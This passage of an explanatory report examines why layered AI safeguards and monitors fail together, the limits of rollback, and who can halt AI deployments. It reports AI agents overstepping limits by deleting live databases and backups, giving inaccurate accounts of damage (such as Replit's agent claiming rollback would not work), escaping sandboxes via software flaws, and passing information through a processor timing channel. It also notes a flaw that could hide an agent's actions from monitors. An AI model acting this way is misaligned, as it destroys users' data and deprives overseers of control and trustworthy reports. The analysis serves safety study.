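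Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that accurate pairwise failure rates are not enough to determine how often a whole group fails together. Suppose three layers each miss half of all cases, and any two both miss a quarter, as they would if their failures were independent. With those pairwise rates, all three might miss the same quarter of cases, or there might be no case that all three miss. Chen tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed the same 17, or 5.2 per cent. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between every pair predicted 2.3 per cent. With only 17 such problems the true rate is uncertain, but the 95 per cent interval starts at 3 per cent, still above the prediction.

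### Safeguards that miss the same cases

Studies of filters and monitors are better evidence than exam results, because filters and monitors are safeguards. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested layers that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action, such as deleting a database. One layer was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the text of the action, and the others were language models acting as judges. Of the 1,119 test actions, 560 should have been blocked.

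Two judges each missed 10.5 per cent of the dangerous actions. If their misses were independent, both would have missed 1.1 per cent, but both missed 5.2 per cent. The rules missed 13.4 per cent. The rules and one of the judges both missed 1.3 per cent, compared with the 1.4 per cent expected from independent misses. The misses of judges from different companies overlapped about as much as those of judges from the same company.

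Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers by dividing the logarithm of the layers' joint miss rate by the logarithm of the geometric mean of their individual miss rates. For the two judges this is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3 layers. Rules combined with a judge came to about two. By the same measure, the three layers in the worked example, with their shared 1 per cent, are equivalent to about two.

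Yang's test detected no correlation between the rules and the judges, but it could not establish that they are independent. The actions came from the project that built the rules, and on another team's set the rules and judges overlapped considerably more. The rules also missed 53 per cent of dangerous actions in an area they were not written for, which included cloud services and databases. Nobody in the study adapted their attacks to get past the layers.

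In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) attacked each layer with knowledge of how it worked. They put seven safeguards around an older open model, estimated the success rate of attacks from separate tests of each safeguard, and compared this with the rate when they attacked the safeguards together. The strongest safeguard was a separate model that classifies requests and answers. Without it, the separate tests predicted that 47 per cent of attacks would succeed, but 57.3 per cent succeeded against the other six together. The best of those six let through 64.7 per cent alone, so adding the other five lowered the success rate by only about seven percentage points.

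The strongest safeguard let through only 3 per cent of one kind of attack but 19 per cent of another, so a company that had tested only the first kind would have overestimated it. The stack also refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts, including 23 that no safeguard refused by itself. Some safeguards change what the model or the next safeguard sees, so testing each one alone is not enough to predict how they behave together. These rates come from one weak model and would be different for a current commercial system.

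Adaptive attackers have defeated combined safeguards that resisted ordinary tests. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite a FAR.AI study in which McKenzie and colleagues broke through an entire pipeline.

### Training methods with the same weak points

Developers train a model to behave well before they surround it with filters and monitors, and Dung and Mai ask whether the training methods also fail together. They assessed seven methods against seven conditions that could defeat them, such as a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, or tasks where checking an answer is as hard as producing it.

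Learning from human ratings, learning from an AI's ratings, and having a weaker model supervise a stronger one all fit easily into current practice, but they had almost the same weaknesses. All five conditions that could make the first method fail could also make the other two fail. Combining them would therefore add little protection in the conditions that worry safety researchers most. Most methods with different weaknesses were more expensive or unproven in leading models.

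Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on argument rather than experiments. They write that one method may be open to deception and collusion, but mark it as safe from both in their table. The comparison is useful for choosing which combinations to test, but it cannot show how often two methods would fail together.

### Risk models built from steps

An attack in several steps raises the same problem, because the attacker has to get past one obstacle after another. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), from the non-profit SaferAI, estimates how much AI could help with cyberattacks. Its model takes its steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, and estimates the chance that an attack gets through the steps relevant to each scenario.

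Its makers considered drawing a detailed tree of attacks on one typical network, but rejected this because data on particular networks are sparse and AI's help to attackers would vary between networks. A list of general tactics applies more widely and lets analysts ask where AI helps attackers most, which a single guess about the overall danger would hide.

One objection is that many of the inputs must be guesses, and errors multiply. If analysts overestimate the chance of success by 20 per cent at each of five steps, the product of the five estimates is about two and a half times too high.

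The steps also depend on each other. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and pass each step 90 per cent of the time, while the others pass each step 30 per cent of the time. Multiplying the average of 60 per cent over five steps gives an 8 per cent chance of success. The true figure is 30 per cent, because the attackers who reach the later steps are mostly the skilled ones. Multiplication is valid if each figure is the chance of passing a step *for an attacker who has passed all the earlier ones*, but experts find that harder to estimate and there is less data on it. The totals are therefore not very reliable. Comparing the same attack with and without AI is more useful, since some of the errors affect both estimates.

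### The case for layers anyway

Defenders of layering can accept most of this evidence and still want more than one layer. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the exact formula for two layers that see the same input. If they miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the share that both miss is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two layers each miss 10 per cent of harmful cases, both miss the same case 1 per cent of the time when their failures are uncorrelated. With a correlation of 0.43, the median for Yang's pairs of judges under a strict count, the figure is 4.9 per cent. That is far worse than 1 per cent, but still about half of what a single layer misses. Whether the second layer is worth adding depends on its drawbacks, including the harmless requests it refuses.

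Companies can also choose layers that work differently from each other. In Yang's tests, adding the rules to three judges caught far more of the remaining dangerous actions than adding a fourth judge, at least when handing an action to a human did not count as stopping it. An extra set of rules for cloud services reduced the rules' misses by a fifth, but the judges had already caught nearly all of those actions, and the whole stack let through exactly the same actions as before. Dung and Mai similarly suggest that researchers should often prefer a less reliable method with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails when the others do.

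Mixing language models helps only in part. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites a study in which mixing reduced correlated failures but gave less than half the reliability gain expected if the models failed independently. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) explains that mixing removes the mistakes peculiar to one model, but some cases are hard for all of them. For example, a user who asks how to halve a tablet may be following a doctor's orders or defying them. If the conversation doesn't show which, every model reading it lacks the same information. A layer that does not depend on reading the text, such as a limit that stops the chatbot from changing prescriptions, would still work.

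### Measuring the whole stack

To find out how well its layers protect in combination, a company has to give every layer the same cases and count how many get past all of them. Live records are not enough, because the monitor and the reviewer never see conversations that the filter blocks. The company could copy a sample of traffic, including harmful conversations planted by the red team, and have every layer judge all of it. It should then attack the assembled stack, because testing the layers separately made Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack look better than it was.

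The sample has to be large. If none of 560 harmful cases got past all three layers, the true joint miss rate could still be about 0.5 per cent, five times the 1 in 1,000 expected if the layers failed independently. Confirming 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 cases with no joint misses. The company also needs to decide in advance what counts as a catch. Yang reversed five conclusions by changing whether a request for human review counted as a catch, and the right choice depends on whether a reviewer is available to respond.

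AI companies could keep a record like the nuclear database, noting which layers missed each failure in live use and why. The record would have to include incidents that one layer missed and another caught. If companies logged only the incidents that got past every layer, each one would look like a common-cause failure, and nobody could calculate how often the other layers fail when one does.

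## What rollback cannot undo

When every other layer misses a fault, the operator can still return to the earlier version. This is reasonable reassurance if the fault is a slow server, since the mistake will be brief, but less so if the system has advised people, acted in other systems, or become something its users depend on. Some people expect any mistake to be brief, and so see little danger in releasing a system that nobody fully understands.

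*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exactly restoring what an AI agent has changed. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever undoes the change must already have the authority to restore that state, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The paper is about single actions, but the conditions also apply to whole releases. When OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o in April 2025, it had the earlier version and the authority to restore it, but millions of people had already read the new version's answers.

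### Harm before the reversal

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that outside evaluation identified the update's flattery and encouragement of self-harm only after release. If the model gave 500 dangerous answers about medicine a week, as in the earlier hypothetical example, 250 people would have received one in the three and a half days before the reversal was complete. The rollback would not help them, because someone who has already stopped taking his pills on the model's advice has no reason to ask the restored model the same question.

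Defenders of live release can reply that car makers and drug companies also find some faults only after people are hurt. They can add that a staged release limits the number harmed. At a 1 per cent stage, two or three people would have received the advice in the same period, though the company might have taken longer to notice the fault.

The company could also use its logs to find the users who had received the advice and send them a correction, as a car maker contacts owners in a recall. This would require someone to search private conversations about health, and the correction would come too late for a user who had already had a heart attack.

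A company can replace a leaked password, which limits the damage to the time before the change, but it cannot replace a leaked medical history. Waghmare and Sufi therefore classify deliberately sending content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards.

Preventing leaks requires looking at actions in combination. Reading a patient's record and opening a web page are each harmless alone, but an agent that reads the record and then opens a page could leak the record by including it in the web address. Once the agent has read something, Waghmare and Sufi's guard requires approval for any action that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list.

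They replayed recorded agent runs to see where the guard would have stepped in. It would have asked for approval before the harmful action in all 29 successful attacks where they could identify that action. A simpler rule, which separated reading from writing, would have asked in 18. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the guard would have asked only nine more times than the simpler rule. However, it caught the 11 additional attacks only because it treated web pages as a possible way for data to get out. All the runs also came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

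### What the Replit agent told its user

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change the live system. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work.

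In a post of 19 July, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, Lemkin wrote that Replit had told him it had destroyed all versions of the database, but that "the rollback did work". Fortune reports that he recovered the data manually. Lemkin thought that Replit's agent had either made up its answer or not known what recovery options existed. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that was still there.

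Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development and live databases, improve its rollback system and add a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, compare this incident with two later ones.

| Incident | What the agent did | What brought the data back |
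| --- | --- | --- |
| Replit, July 2025 | Deleted the live database during a freeze | The platform's rollback |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Deleted the live database and its automatic snapshots while moving infrastructure | A snapshot that Amazon's support staff held internally |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Used an access token from an unrelated file to delete the storage volume that held the live database and its backups | The hosting provider's own backups |

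A snapshot is a copy of a system's state at one moment. In two of the three cases, the agent deleted the customer's own snapshots or backups along with the data. This was a common-cause failure, because the same permissions covered both. Kaya and colleagues point out that in every case the data survived in a layer the agent could not reach.

They also ran experiments, first using scripts to make 22 typical mistakes in four kinds of database. The vendors' minimum backup recipes restored all the protected records that were lost, but on two of the systems an administrator account created by the mistake survived the restoration. An operator who restored only the data would have left that account open.

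The researchers then had small language models work as agents on nine kinds of database with no extra backups. The share of trials with a permanent loss of protected records ranged from zero on Cassandra (432 trials), which by default takes a snapshot before it empties or deletes a table, to 15 per cent on MySQL and SQLite. In more than half of the trials with a loss, the damage was less serious because the agent had destroyed only a spare copy of one table. The researchers' setup had also emptied a MySQL log that might have helped with recovery.

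The agents also reported damage unreliably. In at least a fifth of the trials with damage, the agent never produced a usable report, usually because it reached its turn limit first. At least 4 per cent of the reports the agents did write missed the change or denied it. Larger models may report more reliably, but an operator should still check the database and the backups directly, as Lemkin did.

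### Compensating actions and snapshots

Some effects have no earlier state to restore. Nobody can unsend a payment, but the recipient can refund it. The refund is a compensating action, a step that offsets an earlier one without erasing it. In a saga, which the database researchers Garcia-Molina and Salem described in 1987, a program divides a long job into steps and pairs each with a compensating action. If a step fails, the program runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order.

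Suppose an AI medical assistant books a blood test, cancels a patient's old prescription and orders a new medicine, but the pharmacy rejects the order. The program would reinstate the old prescription and then cancel the blood test. If this took two days, the patient would have missed two days of pills, which no compensating action could undo.

*POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that apply the idea to AI agents. SagaLLM writes the compensating actions when it plans the job. STRATUS keeps a list of what its agents have done, so an "undo agent" can reverse a group of changes if they make matters worse.

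These methods have hardly reached everyday tools. In *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, Hapuarachchi (2026) searched for public reports of people using the recovery features of 38 agent tools in real work. Of 128 reports, 19 describe a full recovery, 54 a partial one and 45 a failure, and ten are unclear. Only one of the 15 rollback reports describes a full recovery. In one case, an undo command also removed the user's own uncommitted work. In another, it reversed the main agent's edits but not those of its helper agents.

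About three-quarters of the reports rest only on GitHub issues, which people usually file when something breaks, so these numbers show how recovery goes wrong but not how often. None of the 38 tools could compensate for an agent's actions in outside systems, although researchers had tested this in three of 12 prototypes. Saved logs did best, with no outright failures, because they let people work out what had happened and repair it.

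Research on agents with long-term memory has a similar gap. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and even fewer covered reversing effects outside the agent. Researchers have begun to test recovery directly. *UndoBench* (2026) measures an agent's ability to do a job separately from its ability to recover when an outside system fails halfway through. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) provides 50 scenarios in which an agent has already caused harm, and people judge which of two attempted repairs is better.

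Restoring even a perfect snapshot can erase later work. Waghmare and Sufi tested files in which an agent edited one paragraph and someone else then edited another. Restoring the whole file erased the second person's work in all four test files, while a merge that removed only the agent's change kept it. When both edits were on the same line, the merge left the decision to a person.

### Approval before irreversible steps

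If an action cannot be undone or offset, the only safeguard left is to stop the agent before it acts. Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes and suggest how much freedom an agent should have in each. The examples here are invented.

| Class | Suggested rule | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No effect | Act freely | Read a public web page |
| Restorable | Act, then notify someone | Edit a private file after saving a copy |
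| Compensable | Ask, or stay within a budget agreed in advance | Book a refundable ticket |
| Hard to recover | Ask every time | Remove a colleague's access |
| Irreversible | Never act alone | Email a patient's records to a stranger |

The boundaries between classes are open to dispute. Waghmare and Sufi's draft list puts 115 of 536 existing tools in the irreversible class. When Sufi reviewed a sample with an AI's help, his ratings matched the draft for only 75 of 148 tools, and he rated most of the others higher than the draft had.

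People also tire of frequent approval requests and look for a way to stop them. In the replay, the guard would have requested approval 1,904 times across 1,209 harmless runs, and only 119 of the 770 runs that had originally succeeded would have finished without interruption. Hapuarachchi describes a user of Google's Gemini CLI coding tool who clicked "allow always" when a software installation got stuck, and then watched the agent delete the contents of the user's home folders.

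Engineers can often make an irreversible action reversible. After the PocketOS incident, the hosting provider changed its system to delay deletions. An email program could similarly hold each message for ten minutes before sending it. Fewer actions then need approval, because a person has time to cancel a mistake. This approach works only in systems the operator controls. When AI companies' agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests in 2026, the companies had no snapshots of those systems and no authority to restore them.

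### Weights that anyone can copy

Casper and colleagues contrast the April update, which OpenAI could reverse, with the company's irreversible release of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. OpenAI published that model's weights, and by the time Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading the model from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

Nobody can reverse the publication of a model. The developer can take down its download page, and hosting sites can remove their copies, which makes the model harder to get, but people who already have it can go on using and sharing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that developers cannot guarantee that users will adopt a repaired version, and that products built on the model inherit its flaws. An organisation that runs a published model can still roll back its own service, since it can keep the old files.

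Published models also lose their safeguards easily. Users can switch off any filter that runs outside the model, and further training can remove the model's refusals. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already retrained thousands of published text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Users who lack the skill to do this can download a version that someone else has altered.

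Developers have a serious case for publishing weights anyway. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) make it in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written on behalf of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. They argue that open weights let outsiders check a developer's claims and study how the model works. Organisations with sensitive data can run the model on their own premises, and people can adapt it to languages that large companies neglect. Security teams can use it without depending on a few suppliers, and the power to develop AI spreads more widely. In a joint paper quoted in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), Microsoft and NVIDIA similarly write that a system's risk depends on its use and safeguards as well as its openness.

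Another argument is that a release adds little danger if people can already get similar help elsewhere. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b before publication. On practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's leading closed models, and other published models performed comparably. By this reasoning, attackers gained little from the release. Tse and colleagues accept the comparison but warn that small increases can add up over many releases. A staged release has the same weakness if each version is compared only with the previous one. The remedy in both cases is to compare each release with a fixed reference.

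Since nobody can recall the weights once they are published, the important safeguards have to come before publication. Developers can, for example, remove dangerous material from the training data, because a user cannot easily extract knowledge the model never learned. Casper and colleagues cite a filtering method that needed less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training, though it also discarded many harmless documents. Another team found filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. Filtering also fails if a user supplies the missing information through a search tool.

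Developers can also judge a model by how harmful testers can make it through retraining. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of their proposed evaluation approaches, and most met none.

The best way to keep rollback possible is to delay publishing the weights. Z.AI first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then offered it more widely as an online service, and published the weights last. It could have withdrawn the model at any time before that last step.

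Tse and colleagues say that if a published model later proves unacceptably dangerous, everyone who hosts, adapts or uses it must respond. They suggest watching altered versions on public sites, looking for signs of misuse in comparable closed systems, and sharing warnings and incident responses. These measures could help potential victims prepare, but they would not recall any copies of the model.

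### A model that people did not want to lose

The permanence of an open-weight release benefits its users, since no company can take the model away from them. ChatGPT's users had no such protection when OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o for most of them. Willison noted at the time that OpenAI gave no notice period and that old GPT-4o conversations opened in GPT-5.

People protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. Altman promised to bring the model back for subscribers, and by 12 August it was available to all paying users. VentureBeat reported that he pledged to give "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed it again.

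Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts from the campaign. About 13 per cent expressed dependence on the model for work or other practical tasks, and about 27 per cent expressed emotional attachment. One person who used it as a creative partner called its sudden loss "a huge blow to business". The posts came from only 381 accounts on one platform over nine days, so they are weak evidence of how common dependence or attachment was among all users.

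Users were attached to GPT-4o partly because of its flattery. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) says the model was known for its people-pleasing style. In the April trial users had liked a more flattering version, and in August similar preferences helped to restore GPT-4o, which had a milder form of the same problem. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a researcher's warning that tuning a model to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) argues for regulating such behaviour before attachment spreads.

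The harm GPT-4o caused is harder to establish than the fault in the model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported on people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, but their reporting does not show how many of them would have had a crisis anyway, or which version was responsible.

OpenAI handled the second withdrawal better. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, and that newer models offered more warmth and more control over tone. Business customers could keep it in their customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's help pages. Fifteen days is a short period to call "plenty of notice", but notice and improved substitutes are the best response to dependence. Lai found that anger about losing the choice of model was central to the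 protest, which supports this approach.

This gradual approach took six months from the first attempt, which is far too long if the model is dangerous. Withdrawing a model also gets harder the longer people use it. OpenAI reversed the April update after only a few days, whereas people had been building habits and businesses around GPT-4o for more than a year. A company that may need to withdraw a model quickly has to arrange a substitute when people are only beginning to depend on the model.

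### Which failures to leave to rollback

These cases support a rule for sorting failures. An operator can leave a failure to rollback if the answer to all four of these questions is yes:

- Will someone notice the failure and reverse it before it seriously harms anyone?
- Do its effects stay in systems the operator can restore, from copies the failing system cannot reach?
- Is there a tested earlier version without the fault?
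- Can users manage without the version being withdrawn?

If any answer is no, the operator has to prevent the failure or change the system until the answer becomes yes.

| Failure | Leave it to rollback? | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stray foreign characters in answers | Yes | Restore the old setting |
| An agent spoils files that have a protected snapshot | Yes | Restore them, keeping later work |
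| The model advises people to stop essential medicine | No | Test for it before release and block such answers |
| An agent deletes a database and its backups | No | Keep backups out of its reach and delay deletions |
| An agent sends private records to outsiders | No | Require approval |
| A published model gives serious help with weapons | No | Test it with its safeguards removed, and withhold the weights if it fails |

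A single fault can belong in both groups. The tendency that made GPT-4o praise a joke business plan also made it endorse a decision to stop taking medication, and OpenAI could not release one without the other. Waghmare and Sufi classify an action by its most serious effect. The same principle makes sense for a release, but applying it strictly would stop almost every update to a popular chatbot. The operator therefore has to estimate before release how often the worst result would occur at full scale, and use rollback to limit the damage if the estimate is wrong.

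## Who can stop a deployment, and whether they do

Rollback can limit the damage from a wrong estimate only if someone with the authority to order it is willing to do so. In April 2025 OpenAI's managers released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, despite their own testers' unease. Some people would still leave such decisions to developers and improve companies' internal rules, while others want an outside authority that can stop a release.

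### Two views of who should decide

People who trust developers to decide whether to stop a deployment cite the developers' knowledge and speed. When a model in training at OpenAI reached the live internet in September 2026, a staff member was reviewing the alert within about 18 minutes, faster than any regulator could have acted.

Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out which safeguards a model needed once it could do certain dangerous things. Anthropic (2026) says it hoped the policy would make safeguards a requirement for launching a model and start a "race to the top" in which rivals copied it. Some of this happened. Anthropic built better filters to meet its own standard, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months.

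The case for outside authority holds even if developers act in good faith. Suppose a faulty model has a probability *p* of causing harm *H* if it stays live, and withdrawing it would cost *C*. Society gains from a withdrawal when *pH* is greater than *C*. But if the company would pay only a share *s* of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, it gains only when *psH* is greater than *C*. For example, if the model has a 2 per cent chance of causing $1 billion in harm, the expected harm is $20 million, so society would gain from a $5 million withdrawal. But a company that would pay a tenth of the harm expects to lose only $2 million by leaving the model live, so it has a financial reason not to withdraw it.

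Officials can have the opposite bias. An official who would face public blame for a disaster but loses nothing when customers lose a service may stop a model even when *pH* is far below *C*. The two sides therefore disagree partly about which mistake is more dangerous.

### What the companies have promised

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the published safety policies of 12 companies in the December 2025 version of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Nine policies set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development, but these commitments vary widely in strength.

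| Company | What it promised |
| --- | --- |
| Microsoft | To pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce |
| Meta | To stop development if a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario and the company cannot reduce the risk |
| Amazon | Not to deploy a model above a critical threshold until its safeguards are adequate |
| xAI | To deploy only if a model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions and is dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK |
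| OpenAI | To halt development of a model at its "Critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic (policy of May 2025) | To withdraw a model that lacks required safeguards and replace it with a less capable one, if interim measures are not enough |

Of these, only xAI's conditions include numbers, and a model that lied 49 per cent of the time would meet one of them. Anthropic's old promise is the only one in the table that amounts to a rollback. The other promises mostly concern unreleased models. The thresholds mostly concern weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so a chatbot that flatters its users would not reach them.

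The person who decides whether to deploy a system usually works for the company. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal safety group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or someone the chief executive appoints makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. Carlucci and colleagues found that public frameworks name who may widen a deployment but not who may narrow one.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

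METR's comparison predates the biggest change in these policies. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and removed the commitment to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable, citing mainly competition. In the July edition, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

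Anthropic found its thresholds hard to apply. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that they are safe, but the tests do not prove that they are dangerous. The company supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies end. It also says that one company may be unable to provide some safeguards alone. RAND has described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

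The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company keeps its existing safeguards and promises a public list of nonbinding safety goals, along with a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. After readers asked for clarification, Anthropic (2026) added in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, though this does not oblige it to pause.

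The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments and barriers to releasing models". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research centre GovAI, reacted similarly at first but became more positive. They note that a footnote in the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They had doubted that the company would ever pause. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

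Williams and Freund would rather Anthropic be honest about its limits than make a promise it would not keep, but they acknowledge that the change has drawbacks. A pause would have shown governments that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and publishing a report that calls the risk unacceptable while defending the release will not have the same effect. Other companies may copy the weaker promise without copying the reports. The reports also depend mostly on Anthropic's own judgement, although its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, must approve a report if the decision to proceed is based partly on comparing Anthropic's risks with those of its competitors.

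The argument for honesty is sound, but it also supports the main case for outside authority. If competition prevents even a company that worries about catastrophe from promising to stop, there is little reason to rely on the promises of less worried companies.

### The stops of 2026

Four stops in 2026 show who acted in practice. *Path to Astra* and OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack give the dates for OpenAI's August pause, and Anthropic's posts give the dates for its halt.

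| What stopped | Who decided | Discovery or trigger | Stop and restart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public access to Claude Fable 5 | US Commerce Department | A report of a way round its safeguards, within three days of launch on 9 June | Stopped on 12 June, back on 1 July |
| Some of OpenAI's training | OpenAI | 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face | Two-week pause, announced on 18 August; largest run restarted on 28 August |
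| Anthropic's outside cyber evaluations and some higher-risk training | Anthropic | Breaches of three organisations, disclosed on 30 July | Halt announced on 31 August; the training pause lasted several weeks |
| Training and internal use of OpenAI's most capable models | OpenAI | 20 September, when a model in training reached the internet | Stopped on 20 September, restarted on 1 October |

Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and was released only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found prompts that made Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

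Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department sent the order. It barred foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The company received the order at 5.21 p.m. and announced the shutdown the same day. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern.

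Anthropic then tested weaker models on the same tasks. Several found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it lists for the exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to the security commitments.

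The controls lasted 18 days. According to Anthropic, government researchers tested the old and new filters and found both extraordinarily strong. If the old filter was already that good, the promises of cooperation may have mattered as much as the repair in bringing the model back. The government's reasons remain unclear.

OpenAI announced its August pause up to four weeks after linking its agents to the Hugging Face attack. It used the pause to isolate its research systems from the internet and extend its monitoring. Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* (2026), a Russian news report, gives the company's estimate that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power the monitored models use. While the largest training run was paused, OpenAI continued smaller ones to check how the models behaved and whether the new safeguards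 worked.

Twenty-three days after the largest run restarted, a configuration error let another model reach the internet. The August repairs had not prevented this, but monitoring caught it quickly, and this time OpenAI stopped training the same day. Before restarting, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that the agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the company's settings, which let them escape their sandboxes and reach the internet. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* describes a test in which agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged information through tiny differences in how fast a shared processor responded.

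The stop led OpenAI to repair the flaws and move training offline, where its models use a stored copy of web pages instead of the live internet. But OpenAI itself decided when the repairs were good enough. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), it announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. In a review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had repaired everything that affected its live safeguards, but they had not verified this.

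Anthropic's evaluations had been breaching other organisations since as early as April, so its halt came months after the first harm. Anthropic, too, decided when to resume.

All three stops by companies interrupted training or testing and delayed future products. Only the government's order removed a model that the public was using.

### What the law allows

| Rule | Who acts | What it provides | Status in late 2026 |
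| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 20 | The provider | A duty to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a high-risk system that breaks the Act | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The European Commission | A power to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | A duty to publish and follow a safety framework and report serious incidents | In force since 1 January 2026 |
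| New York's RAISE Act | The developer | A duty to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| White House accord | The six companies that signed | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Signed on 29 September 2026, voluntary |

Article 20 covers systems for "high-risk" uses such as hiring or medical devices, so it would not usually apply to a general chatbot. Article 93 covers the models behind chatbots. The Commission can first discuss the problem with the provider and accept a binding commitment to fix it. If the provider refuses a request, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As far as is publicly known, the Commission has not yet used Article 93 to remove a model.

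California's law gives the state no power to order a withdrawal, but it may require a company to follow its own stop rule. METR quotes the law as requiring a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" its framework. A company can still change the framework if it publishes the new version with a justification. Anthropic also keeps a separate document for its legal duties, so California may not be able to enforce a promise in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy.

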